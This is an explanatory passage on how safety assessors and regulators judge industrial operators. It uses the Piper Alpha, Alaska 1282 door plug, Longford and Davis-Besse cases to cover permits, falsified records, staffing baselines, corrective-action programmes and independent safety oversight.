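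On 6 July 1988, one of the platform's two condensate pumps, which handled a flammable mixture of light hydrocarbons, was out of service for repair. A separate permit covered the removal of its relief valve for testing. The valve work was unfinished when the shift ended, so the supervisor suspended that permit and returned it to the control room without telling operations staff the status of the work. A loosely fitted blank covered the open pipe and was hard to see from the pump. Neither permit referred to the other, and staff had probably filed them in different places. Nobody mentioned the valve at the shift handover.

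Later that evening the other pump stopped. The night crew knew about the pump repair but not about the missing valve, and they started that pump. The blank leaked, and the vapour ignited. This is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven because most of the equipment stayed on the seabed and key witnesses had died, as Vielvoye (1990) reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

Rae said that Occidental, the platform's operator, normally shut the platform down for three to six weeks to test its relief valves, but kept production running in the summer of 1988 because demand and cash flow were high. Rae did not know the valve work was under way.

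Occidental's lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no sign of trouble. Management did not review the system independently, and took the lack of bad news to mean that "things were going all right". Yet a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about permits at a meeting at corporate headquarters earlier that year, and the company had already pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death, to which a permit fault had contributed. Both contradicted the operator's reports, but managers made no substantial improvements.

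A better audit by the company, on fire protection in 1983, recommended that the platform stop switching its diesel fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. The practice continued, and on the night of the fire the pumps were on manual and nobody could reach them to start them.

Inspectors from Britain's Department of Energy visited the Piper Alpha platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the disaster. They checked a sample and used it to judge the whole platform. Even allowing for the sampling, Cullen, as Vielvoye quotes him, found the inspections so superficial that they revealed little about the platform's safety. He said they had missed "clear cut and readily ascertainable deficiencies". He partly blamed persistent understaffing and poor guidance, but also doubted that inspections of this type could ever assess how an operator manages safety.

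Even allowing for hindsight, an inspector could have found some of these deficiencies quickly. The platform was supposed to hold an evacuation drill every week, but its records for one six-month period listed only 13. In a test in May 1988, about half the sprinkler heads in one production module were blocked. The permits would also have been easy to sample. The inquiry did not publish a rate for missing entries, but if only one permit in five had lacked a signature, a random sample of 20 would have had about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one unsigned permit.

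Cullen proposed that operators audit their own safety management and that a new regulator review those audits selectively, carry out further audits where it saw a need and inspect the results. In the House of Commons debate on the report, one speaker said the regulator should "audit the monitoring and test the actual results" (Hansard, 1991). The evidence from Piper Alpha shows why testing the results matters. A regulator that only audited Occidental's monitoring would have found a named person doing regular checks and reporting no problems.

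### Work that left no record

Airlines that put fewer seats in the Boeing 737-9 need fewer exits, so Boeing can fill two of the door openings with panels called door plugs. On 5 January 2024, the left plug came off an Alaska Airlines aircraft as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the accident investigators' final report, concluded that the four bolts that should have held the plug down were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights before it came free.

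The bolts were in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory at Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had workers on site to replace the rivets, but they needed the plug opened to reach them, and only Boeing staff could open it. Under Boeing's procedure, anyone who disturbed an installation that inspectors had accepted had to create a removal record. The record cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for putting everything back and required a final quality inspection. A note in Boeing's tracking system on 17 September reminded people to create the record before removing anything.

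Somebody opened the door plug on 18 September without creating a record of the work. The only member of the door team with experience of the task was on leave. Somebody closed the plug the next evening, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph taken at 6.39 p.m. shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible bolt positions. Workers then covered the area with insulation and a wall panel. On 20 September, a quality inspector signed off the order linked to the rivet repair after checking that the steps had been signed. She told investigators that she had not looked at the aircraft as part of the sign-off.

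Everyone who gave a statement said they did not know who had opened the plug. The NTSB reconstructed the dates from messages, photographs, time cards and entry logs. It could not establish why nobody recorded the opening, or whether the person responsible understood that a record was required. It found that the procedure was more than 50 pages long, referred to several other documents and listed more exceptions than cases in which a record was required. Boeing executives described the procedure as complex.

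On paper, a list of reinstallation steps, a worker's signature and a quality inspection protected the bolts. All three depended on somebody creating the removal record, so without it they all failed. An assessor counting controls might have mistaken them for independent layers of protection. The order for the rivet area was a partial exception, because it could have led to another visual check for open holes if staff had marked the unfinished steps correctly.

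After the accident, investigators searched Boeing's system for every documented opening or removal of a door plug since production began. They found 62, involving 28 aircraft, and each had the proper removal record. An auditor who checked some or all of those files would have reported perfect compliance, because the system contained only the jobs for which somebody had followed the procedure.

A reader who knew the aircraft could have noticed from the rivet order that a removal record was missing, because workers could reach the rivets only by opening the plug. Boeing's quality inspector told investigators that an inspector should have established at the outset whether the repair required a removal and, if so, made sure that the record was attached.

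Sampling finished aircraft would have been a poor substitute for checking procedures and records against the work. The FAA ordered checks on 171 aircraft after the accident, and airlines found the bolts in place on every other aircraft they inspected. If inspectors had opened up 59 of the 171 at random beforehand, they would have had about a 35 per cent chance of including the faulty one.

### The FAA's audits of Boeing

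Between October 2022 and September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at the Renton factory: 53 of particular products, 22 by principal inspectors and one of the whole quality system. They recorded 68 alleged failures to comply, including 33 in the control of manufacturing processes and 10 in the control of documents, but none that referred to the procedure for removing parts.

The FAA knew about problems with that procedure from 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023. Boeing had reported nine of them itself, and the problems came back after each correction. But the FAA planned its audits with a risk-scoring tool that rated Renton as high risk largely because of its size, and the inspectors did not know how the tool chose areas for them to examine. The NTSB found it unclear whether past findings affected the next year's audit plan. The FAA also generally destroyed its enforcement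 records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern harder to see.

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. That criticism is fair for the procedure, given its history, but it would be less fair for the missing bolts, which an ordinary audit was unlikely to find.

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing 737 MAX production. The New York Times, which had seen a presentation of the results, reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits, with 97 alleged failures to comply, and that Spirit had failed seven of 13. These figures are closer to the earlier ones than they seem. The 89 audits of Boeing produced 1.1 alleged failures each, compared with 0.9 for the 76 audits of the previous year. The two sets covered different kinds of audit, so the comparison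 is rough, but much of the increase in alleged failures came from doing more than a year's worth of auditing in six weeks.

Such counts also depend on what the auditor compares the work with. Press reports emphasized a Spirit mechanic's use of dish soap on a door seal, but according to the NTSB, an engineering drawing allowed dish soap for door-plug seals. The breach its investigators recorded at Spirit was the use of petroleum jelly, which had no bearing on the accident.

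The FAA put more inspectors in the factory and stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production. In September 2025, it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for hundreds of quality-system violations between September 2023 and February 2024. That month it also let Boeing's delegated staff resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. In October 2025, it raised the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 42. The FAA has been slower to fix its own methods. It set target dates for improvements that run to March 2028 in response to a critical audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The NTSB has asked it to redesign its audit planning so that recurring faults are easier to spot, and to keep its records for longer than five years.

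Boeing made the right answer easier to reach by revising the procedure and allowing only people with extra training to start a removal record. It has also designed retaining devices that would hold the plug even without the bolts, and workers could not fit the wall panel until these devices were engaged. Removed bolts would hang on cords so that anyone could see they were out. In May 2025, Boeing expected new aircraft to have these parts from some time in 2026, once the FAA had certified them. A physical barrier seems more dependable than another signature for preventing a rare and dangerous omission.

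### Records made for the auditor

The door-plug record was missing. Other records exist but describe work that nobody did, or that somebody did differently. Certain signs should make an assessor look more closely:

- *Identical entries.* Real measurements vary slightly. Thirty valves that all open at exactly the same pressure, or a month of inspection notes with the same spelling mistake, suggest copying.
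- *Impossible timings.* A fitter signs for six two-hour tests in one afternoon, or for two jobs at opposite ends of the site in the same minute. The time cards may show that the fitter was on holiday.
- *No recorded failures.* If about 5 per cent of valves of this type normally fail on the bench, the chance of 100 passes in a row is only 0.6 per cent. Either these valves are unusually good or the tests are not finding the bad ones.
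- *Results just inside the limit.* The false pollution readings in Gujarat clustered in this way.
- *Tools that were somewhere else.* The form gives the serial number of a pressure gauge that was away for calibration on that date.
- *Entries made in a burst.* The computer's own time stamps may show that somebody created 80 records on the weekend before the audit.

Most of these patterns have innocent explanations. A gauge marked only in steps of five will give many identical readings, and a fitter who spends the day outdoors may enter all the results at four o'clock. The assessor should respond to a suspicious pattern by repeating a measurement or inspecting a part before accusing anyone.

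For example, on 6 September 2023, a contract mechanic and a contract quality inspector working for Spirit recorded that the faulty rivets beside the door plug had been removed and replaced. The same day, Boeing's quality staff looked at the rivets and wrote that they were "just painted over". Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another he was working on. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the inspector, who should have caught the mistake, also signed. The form was complete and looked ordinary, and Boeing found the error only because somebody looked at the rivets themselves.

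An assessor who finds a false record should then check other work done by the same person, on the same shift or with the same form. If all the false records come from one person, the operator can deal with the problem fairly easily. If many people on different shifts have been signing for tests they did not do, the operator has probably scheduled more tests than its staff have time to carry out.

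## Judging training, staffing and organisational change

False signatures may mean that the operator has too few people, or people who don't understand what the tests protect. To find out, an assessor usually lists the tasks that safety depends on, works out the skills and posts those tasks require, and compares these with the people the operator has. The headcount and the training budget aren't enough to settle the question.

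### From tasks to posts

The list of tasks should come from the analysis of the plant's hazards, because an assessor who starts from the organisation chart will see only how the company already divides the work.

Suppose a refinery's analysis shows that a vessel will overheat within 15 minutes if a cooling pump stops. Someone has to notice the alarm, rule out a sensor fault, start the standby pump and, if that fails, shut the unit down. The assessor asks how many people this takes on a night shift and what each of them must know. If the person who shuts the unit down must also call the fire brigade and account for everyone on site, the work needs more than one person.

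Rare tasks need the most attention. People get better at daily jobs by doing them, but an operator may work for 20 years without seeing a particular emergency.

### Certificates and competence

A training record shows that somebody attended a course and perhaps passed a test, but not that they could use the knowledge two years later with several alarms sounding. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), a body for insurers in the Lloyd's market, warns of a "stark difference" between the perceived value of a company's training and an operator's real ability to deal with a plant upset.

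The assessor should therefore look at the test as well as the result. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) sets out five principles that some British nuclear operators use for such tests. A valid test measures the skill itself, so a multiple-choice paper would not be a valid test of welding, however carefully it was marked. The work must be the candidate's own, cover everything the job requires and be recent, usually from the past three to six months. All candidates must be judged by the same standard.

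A practical test is better evidence of competence for most safety tasks. The assessor can ask a technician to talk through an unusual fault beside the equipment, or watch a crew handle one on a simulator. A simulator exercise also shows whether crew members share information and who makes decisions. But it can only include faults that somebody thought to program, and the crew know that something is about to go wrong.

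American reactor operators need a personal licence from the NRC. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024), applicants first complete the plant's training programme. They then take a 75-question multiple-choice paper and an operating test run by the NRC, which includes a walk through the plant and an exercise on its simulator. Senior operators answer another 25 questions and take a more demanding operating test. The plant may write the examination for the NRC to approve, or ask the NRC to write it.

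The Inspector General judged the NRC's oversight of these examinations effective and reliable. The auditors reviewed 15 queries about the rules, four of which exposed gaps in the guidance or the application form. The audit covered the examination process, so it can't show how well people who pass later run reactors.

The NRC used to expect each of its four regional offices to write at least one examination a year, which kept its examiners in practice. The commissioners dropped this expectation on 26 January 2026 in *Staff Requirements* (2026). NRC staff had argued for the change in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). They estimated that plants were billed for an extra 650 to 750 hours when the NRC wrote an examination, and said some plants had asked the agency not to write theirs. The NRC would still write some examinations, such as those for new reactor technologies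 or for plants whose examination security a region doubted.

The change is modest, since the old rule guaranteed only about four NRC-written examinations a year. The NRC still approves the examinations that plants write, and it still runs the operating test. But a plant has an interest in its candidates passing, and an examiner who only reviews other people's questions may become worse at noticing what those questions leave out. NRC staff replied that reviews, refresher training and workshops maintain this skill. Their evidence was mainly the opinion of chief examiners, who also found the old rule burdensome.

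### The British nuclear baseline

In Britain, Condition 36 of the site licence requires the operator to provide adequate money and staff for safe operation, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety.

The operator keeps a *nuclear baseline*, a record of the posts, numbers of people and skills that nuclear safety requires. ONR's inspectors can compare it with the people in post, and the operator uses it to judge proposed reorganisations. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes the baseline as a significant part of the "safety case for the organisation". The forum's guide is the industry's own view of good practice, although ONR helped to develop it.

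The operator has to decide how far down the organisation the baseline should go. ONR expects it to reach the level at which work no longer affects nuclear safety. The forum warns that including everybody would divert attention from the posts that matter most, which is a reason to leave out posts with only an indirect link to safety, such as the canteen staff who feed the control-room staff.

The baseline must also describe more than the minimum crew, which may be just enough people to shut the plant down and respond to an emergency. A plant that ran at that level for months would have nobody to investigate faults, update procedures or train newcomers.

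Staffing totals can hide serious gaps. In an example from the forum's guide, the rows add up to nine required posts and 12 people. But all three extra people work in policy and strategy, while the safety manager is about to retire and nobody has planned a replacement. The example also includes an engineer with no immediate successor. The industry would call this engineer a singleton, meaning the only person with a skill the organisation needs.

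Inspectors can track vacancies, overtime, temporary promotions, missed training and the number of people new to their jobs. None of these figures is reliable alone. Low overtime may mean there are enough staff or that work is left undone, and a manager can reduce vacancies to zero by abolishing the empty posts. Inspectors should therefore compare the current staffing baseline with earlier versions and ask who approved each reduction.

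### When a shortage becomes visible

Suppose a plant has five shifts, each needing four qualified people, so it needs 20 in total. It has 21, but three will retire, in months 10, 20 and 24, and a replacement takes 18 months to train.

| Month | Event | Qualified staff if nobody trains a replacement | Compared with the 20 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Today | 21 | 1 spare |
| 2 | Last chance to start training for the second retirement | 21 | 1 spare |
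| 6 | Last chance to start training for the third retirement | 21 | 1 spare |
| 10 | First retirement | 20 | None spare |
| 20 | Second retirement | 19 | 1 short |
| 24 | Third retirement | 18 | 2 short |

Both deadlines for starting training pass while the plant still has a spare person. A manager who waits until the gap appears in month 20 can't fill it until month 38. If recruitment takes four months, the plant should have started it two months ago.

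Some trainees will also fail or leave. If each has a 75 per cent chance of qualifying, a plant that starts two has only a 56 per cent chance of getting both replacements. It would need to start four to raise that chance to about 95 per cent.

Even 20 people may be too few. The forum recommends allowing for leave, training and sickness. If these take up 11 weeks a year and everyone otherwise works 40 hours a week, keeping four people on duty round the clock requires 21.3 people. With 18, each would average about 47 hours in the weeks they worked. The rota could still look full, so an inspector might see the shortage only in the overtime records.

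Hiring experienced people from elsewhere would be quicker, if any are available. In papers for the Chester workshop, published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the Hungarian contributors said people with nuclear experience were usually unavailable, so companies had to hire people from other industries and train them. The Korean contributors expected new operators to recruit from existing ones, which would move the shortage to another plant.

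### Controlling a reorganisation

Engineers assess the risk before they alter a reactor's cooling system. An operator can treat organisational changes the same way, by assessing the risk before it merges two departments, moves specialists to head office or leaves a post empty. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum recommends assuming that every change could affect nuclear safety unless somebody can justify the opposite.

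The manager proposing the change explains why it is needed and considers other ways of achieving the same aim. The operator then assesses whether the new structure might lack a skill and whether the transition could cause problems if experienced people leave before their successors are ready. Someone independent of the proposal challenges the assessment, and riskier changes get more scrutiny. The operator may set hold points, at which work on the change stops until a condition is met, such as a successor passing an assessment. After the change, the operator checks the results and updates the baseline.

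A manager can avoid close scrutiny by dividing a large staffing cut into small ones that each look harmless. Long absences can have the same effect as a cut, and ONR suggests treating any over four weeks as longer-term. An inspector should compare the register of changes with payroll records from several years, because the register, like Boeing's removal records, includes only the cases that somebody entered. Entries made after the change are another warning sign.

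### Judging contractors' work

An operator that uses contractors still needs people who understand the work. The British term *intelligent customer* means an organisation or person able to specify what a contractor should supply and judge whether the result meets the specification. Without this ability, an operator might hire one company to write a safety analysis and another to review it, and have nobody who could tell whether either had done its job well.

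Contractors who fill a continuing safety role belong in the nuclear baseline alongside employees. A company that occasionally maintains a crane does not belong there, but the operator needs a named person who can judge its work. The forum allows embedded contractors to fill some core roles, provided the operator keeps enough of its own employees to understand the plant's design and oversee outside work.

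An inspector can usefully ask the person responsible for a contract when they last rejected something and why. If they have accepted every report for five years, the contractor may be excellent, but the inspector should ask that person to explain one of the reports without the contractor present.

### Senior managers

Senior managers control the budgets and staffing that everyone else depends on, so the assessor should examine their competence too. A director should be able to explain what could destroy the plant, which controls prevent it and which of those controls is weakest, but doesn't need to know how to calculate the stress in a vessel.

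Most companies say anybody may stop unsafe work. The assessor can ask about the last few times someone stopped production, including how long the decision took and what happened to that person afterwards. The most informative entries in budget records are the requests managers refused or postponed, particularly if the same safety study appears year after year. The bonus formula also matters, because a bonus based on injury rates may encourage managers to prevent falls while doing nothing to prevent an explosion.

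These checks rely largely on records and past decisions, whereas a safety-culture assessment includes interviews about leaders' values. The British controls on organisational change also apply to the board, because replacing an experienced technical director with someone from finance may matter more than losing a technician.

### Longford

On 25 September 1998, a vessel broke open at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia. Two employees died and eight were injured. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the loss of gas supplies affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion. The state government appointed former High Court judge Daryl Dawson to lead a Royal Commission, which reported in June 1999.

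Gas Plant 1, the oldest of three at the site, used circulating oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from the gas. That morning the warm oil pumps stopped while cold liquid kept flowing, and part of the plant cooled to about –48°C. Ice formed on vessels that normally ran hot, and their steel became brittle. Staff restarted the flow of warm oil to try to stop a leak in a heat exchanger. The sudden heat cracked another vessel, and the escaping vapour caught fire when it reached heaters about 170 metres away.

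The people around the leak had more than 200 years' experience at Longford between them, but the Commission found that none had recognised the danger. Esso's training had not covered the loss of warm oil, the lowest safe temperatures or the conditions that make steel brittle. The operating manual also omitted the loss of warm oil and the lowest safe temperatures, and had no procedure for shutting down or starting up the plant. Spindler (1999), in *Gas commission highlights safety problems*, reported testimony from Grant Cummings, a control-room operator, that nobody had taught him the critical minimum temperatures in 17 years. The operations manager said he had not known about the hazard either.

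Esso had moved its engineers from Longford to Melbourne, about 200 kilometres away. It gave them live plant data and kept a company aeroplane for visits, but the Commission thought the move had made specialist knowledge less readily available at the site. Esso did not apply its procedure for managing change to the move. An engineer on site might have recognised the ice as a sign of danger.

The number of supervisors and associated staff had fallen from 25 in 1993 to 17 in 1998, and shift supervisors' work had become largely administrative. On the day of the accident, the plant manager was at another site and the post of operations superintendent was vacant. The acting superintendent was on holiday and his substitute was ill. Maintenance staff had also fallen, from 67 to 58, but the Commission found that Esso's maintenance practices had not contributed to the accident. An assessor therefore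 has to establish which tasks a cut affected before calling it dangerous.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) might have revealed the hazard. In a HAZOP, a team that includes engineers who know the plant goes through it item by item, asking what would happen if flow, temperature or pressure departed from normal. Esso had never carried one out on Gas Plant 1. Exxon, Esso's parent company, concluded in an internal report that a detailed study might have identified the low-temperature hazard, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999). A nuclear-style baseline would not have filled this gap by itself, because if nobody knows that losing warm oil is dangerous, the task of responding to it won't be listed or trained for.

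Esso blamed its workers, particularly James Ward, the operator at Gas Plant 1's control panel. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a left-wing outlet hostile to the company, reported that the Commission rejected this. The Commission found that the main cause was Esso's failure to give employees the knowledge they needed. The evidence supports this finding, because the operations manager had the same gap in his knowledge. A different Longford operator at the panel would probably have changed little. A jury later convicted Esso of breaching the state's workplace safety law.

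An external team assessed Esso's management system favourably in March and April 1998, about six months before the explosion. Exxon had developed the system after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, and safety specialists thought highly of it. Its 11 elements included risk assessment, training and management of change, all of which proved deficient at Longford. *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1999) reported that the Commission called the system repetitive, circular and impenetrable. One worker told the World Socialist Web Site (1999) that the "charts and paperwork look magnificent" but that the reality was different.

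The missing knowledge was harder to find than it looks in hindsight, because an assessment team can't study every possible fault. But the operating manual had no shutdown procedure and the oldest plant had no HAZOP study, and both were basic omissions. The team could have found the first by opening the manual in the control room and the second by asking for the study.

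## Testing whether the operator finds and fixes its own problems

An outside team can study only a few of the faults a plant might have. The operator's own staff are there every day, so the regulator depends on them to find and fix most problems. Staff do this through the corrective-action programme, the operator's system for dealing with reported problems.

Many regulators treat this programme as the most revealing internal control because problems with the others should be reported through it, such as a failed valve test, an unsigned permit or a procedure nobody can follow. The records also show how managers responded to each problem and how long they took. Staff at an American nuclear plant typically write several thousand reports a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), far more than visiting inspectors could produce. The NRC relies on these programmes so heavily that it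 keeps a reactor in its normal oversight process only if the reactor's programme meets minimum standards.

### Following one report

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant bench-tests a relief valve from a safety system and finds that it doesn't open at its set pressure. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024), inspection procedure 71152, sets out what inspectors should look for as the operator deals with such a problem.

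A technician who finds a stuck valve should report it promptly, even if a tap with a hammer frees it. Control room staff also need to know, because they must decide whether the safety system can still work. Inspectors check that staff report small problems as well as large ones, and in enough detail for that decision. They also compare the faults they find with those in the company's records. If they keep finding faults that staff have walked past, staff are probably reporting too little.

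Inspectors ask staff, mostly people who don't supervise anyone, whether reporting problems is worth the time. They also ask whether a supervisor has to approve a report and whether the person who wrote it learns the outcome. Fear of punishment is only one reason people don't report problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the operator often assigned a problem to whoever had reported it. Engineers already had too much work, and some problems never entered the programme, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

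The operator then ranks the report, which determines how soon anyone acts and how deeply they investigate. For the most serious problems, the NRC expects the operator to find the root cause and prevent a repeat. A lower rank means less work, so inspectors look for serious problems that the operator has treated as routine. Reading the technician's own description helps, because a title such as "valve failed test" could describe either a trivial fault or a dangerous one.

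The investigation should establish why the valve stuck and what else has the same fault. If the cause was the wrong grease, other valves may contain it, and the buyer who ordered it may have made similar mistakes with other supplies. Inspectors are concerned when an operator repeatedly names the wrong cause or doesn't look beyond the first faulty part.

To fix the problem, the plant might replace the grease in every affected valve and correct the purchase order. Some of the work may have to wait for the next shutdown. Inspectors accept a delay if the operator has assessed the risk and put a temporary safeguard in place. They also check that the finished work fixed the original fault. An operator that loosens an acceptance limit, declares a faulty part fit to use as it is, or keeps issuing the same work order may be tolerating a problem instead of fixing it.

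Some months later, somebody should test the valves again to see whether the change of grease worked. The NRC requires its inspectors to look for trends twice a year and follow at least four issues in depth each year. A team also visits every two years, with a budget of about 250 hours. For problems that develop slowly, such as pipe erosion, the team reviews at least five years of records.

If a plant writes 5,000 reports a year, 250 hours every two years comes to 90 seconds per report. The team therefore has to choose a small number, using estimates of risk and suggestions from inspectors who know the plant, and it can easily leave out an important one.

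### Why closure rates mislead

Managers like to track the share of problem reports that staff close on time, because it is easy to count and chart.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed on time | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) |
| Closed, but the problem recurs | 95 (20% of 475) | 20 (5% of 400) |
| Lasting fixes | 380 | 380 |
| Still open | 25 | 100 |
| Unsolved (recurring or open) | 120 | 120 |

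Both operators have solved 380 problems and failed to solve 120, although A looks much better on the chart. B's managers know about more of their unsolved problems, since their list of open reports includes 100 of the 120, while A's includes only 25. A's staff may be relying on equipment that they wrongly think somebody has repaired.

This doesn't make B the safer plant. Its 100 open reports might include the emergency pumps, while A's failures might all concern office lighting. An inspector therefore has to look at how serious the problems are as well as the totals. A could also improve its closure rate without fixing anything, by closing each report as soon as somebody writes a work order. When a problem returns, A can log it as a new one and close it on time again.

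An inspector can estimate the recurrence rate by picking closed reports at random and checking whether each problem came back. In a sample of 30, the chance of finding four or more recurrences is about 88 per cent at A and 6 per cent at B. The sample should include reports closed long enough ago for the fault to return. If a valve takes two years to corrode, a check after six months will make any repair look successful.

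### The layers above the programme

Line managers run the corrective-action programme and supply the people and money for repairs. They know the work best, but they also have to meet production targets. Many operators therefore add an independent safety function, whose specialists can challenge a decision, such as a plan to restart with a known leak, before it takes effect. Internal auditors later examine a sample of the work, including the safety function's. A board committee should hear from both the safety specialists and the auditors without the chief executive editing what they say.

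These layers are less useful if they all rely on the same information. An auditor who reads only the line managers' reports will probably repeat their mistakes, and the board committee may then take the audit as confirmation. NRC inspectors therefore compare the operator's audits with their own observations. If an audit praised work that the inspectors found to be poor, they have reason to doubt the auditors' other conclusions.

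Most companies can produce an organisation chart that shows an independent safety function. To find out whether it is independent in practice, an assessor can ask three questions:

- *Who appoints its head?* The assessor should also ask who sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. A plant manager who controls all of these has a strong hold over the function, much as Boeing's supervisors did over the engineers who worked for the FAA. Requiring the board committee to approve the appointment and any dismissal gives the head more protection.
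- *Who can overrule it?* Somebody has to be able to, or the safety specialists would end up running the plant. But this should be somebody senior to the manager who wants to go ahead, and the board should receive the reasons in writing.
- *What happened the last time it objected?* The assessor should read the file, find out who decided and ask what became of the person who objected.

The answer to the last question is the hardest to fake. If the function has not objected to anything for five years, the assessor can pick a risky decision from that period and ask what advice the specialists gave. The same questions would suit an internal audit team at an AI developer.

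### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, which belonged to FirstEnergy, cools its reactor with pressurised water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor head, a carbon-steel lid more than 6 inches thick, closes the top of the vessel. The control rods pass through it in metal tubes called nozzles. If a nozzle cracks, the escaping water usually turns to steam and leaves dry boric acid, which does little harm. But if the acid stays wet, it can corrode carbon steel, at around 4 inches a year in some tests.

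The industry and the NRC had considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that routine inspections would find a leak before it did serious damage. But nobody verified that plants were carrying out those inspections.

From late 1998, boric acid kept collecting on the coolers for the air around the reactor. According to the NRC task force, staff had cleaned them 28 times by May 2001. The engineer in charge requested the next cleaning as soon as the last one was done. A closure chart would have shown each cleaning as a completed job.

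Boric acid also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors that were supposed to detect leaks. Staff had normally changed the filters once a month, but now they had to change them every week or two, and sometimes daily. In May 1999 the filters began to collect reddish-brown dust. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere.

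The operator moved the monitors' sampling points to places where the filters clogged less, and brought in four large filters to clean the air. It also persuaded the NRC to relax a rule that could have forced a shutdown when the monitors were out of service. These measures kept the reactor running but did nothing about the leak, and moving the sampling points may have made the monitors worse at detecting it.

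For a while there was a plausible explanation. In October 1998, the operator had altered the pipework on some safety valves, which let leakage escape into the reactor building. It reversed the change in May 1999 and the leak rate fell, though only to between three and five times its earlier average. This was still well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, but the filters kept clogging. Anyone checking whether the repair had worked should have realised there was another leak.

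The operator had also received a warning in 1998, when boric acid dissolved one nut and most of a second on a different valve. The NRC penalised the operator, which responded with an hour of training that some of the people who later dealt with the reactor head did not receive. At an industry workshop in May 2001, a year after staff had found red-brown deposits on the reactor head, a Davis-Besse engineer listed the lessons from the valve, including that staff had not recognised such deposits as a sign of severe corrosion.

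Staff had found boric acid on the reactor head at three successive refuelling shutdowns, in 1996, 1998 and 2000. They inspected the head with a camera pushed through small holes and, in 1996, could see only 50 to 60 per cent of the surface. A plan for larger openings dated from 1990, but the operator cancelled it in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times. The operator also left a 1996 report on rust-coloured deposits open for nearly three years, then closed it partly because it assumed that dry acid on a hot reactor head would do no harm.

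By 2000 the deposits were so thick that they blocked the camera. Workers washed the head with hot water, but others took the equipment away after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge. The deposits near the centre were still there when the reactor restarted. One manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision not to finish cleaning.

The internal checks did not help. Quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in getting the head thoroughly cleaned, but they relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes. The operator disbanded its independent safety engineering group in 2000 and gave the work to the quality department. In 2001, a separate review board observed that a leak was fouling the coolers, which the staff already knew. Somebody also told the employee-concerns office about the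 incomplete cleaning, but the office apparently did not process the concern.

Between 1991 and 2001, the engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. The task force did not study the effects of these cuts in detail, but it found that the remaining engineers were overstretched and often new to their jobs.

### How the NRC missed the corrosion

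The NRC's senior resident inspector learned of the deposits on the head in 2000 but did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He had reviewed the plant's boric acid programme favourably the year before and expected the programme to deal with the deposits. The resident inspectors knew most, and perhaps all, of the facts needed to work out that the nozzles were leaking, but nobody put those facts together.

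In February 2001, an NRC team inspected the corrective-action programme under an earlier version of procedure 71152. The team chose its sample from a list of one-line summaries and did not select one that mentioned boric acid leaking from holes above the reactor flange. The full report included photographs and an estimate of 15 gallons. The branch chief responsible for the plant had not suggested that the team review the leakage because he did not consider it significant enough.

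Davis-Besse also had a good reputation. Its last formal assessment under the NRC's old rating system, for 1995 to 1997, showed a high level of safety performance, and almost everyone the task force interviewed in the regional office considered it a good performer. GAO found that this reputation led to fewer inspections and questions. Under the rating system that began in 2000, the NRC recorded only minor findings at the plant, none about the leak. Regional managers were also busy with plants they considered worse.

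In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles, which could eventually make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked plants at high risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. By the end of November, every other plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had found cracked nozzles. The NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

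The delay kept the damaged reactor running for almost seven more weeks, though it did not cause the corrosion, which had probably been under way for years. GAO criticised the decision because the NRC had used guidance written for a different purpose and took more than a year to explain its reasoning. GAO's consultants thought the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's own estimate was above the level it generally accepted. The NRC replied that its guidance on shutdowns was sufficient and that it had to rely on operators for complete and accurate information.

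After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles. In early March 2002, one nozzle tipped sideways while they were repairing it, although several inches of steel should have held it in place. Beside it they found a cavity the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. A US Department of Energy summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, calls the event a near miss and notes that workers discovered the damage by chance.

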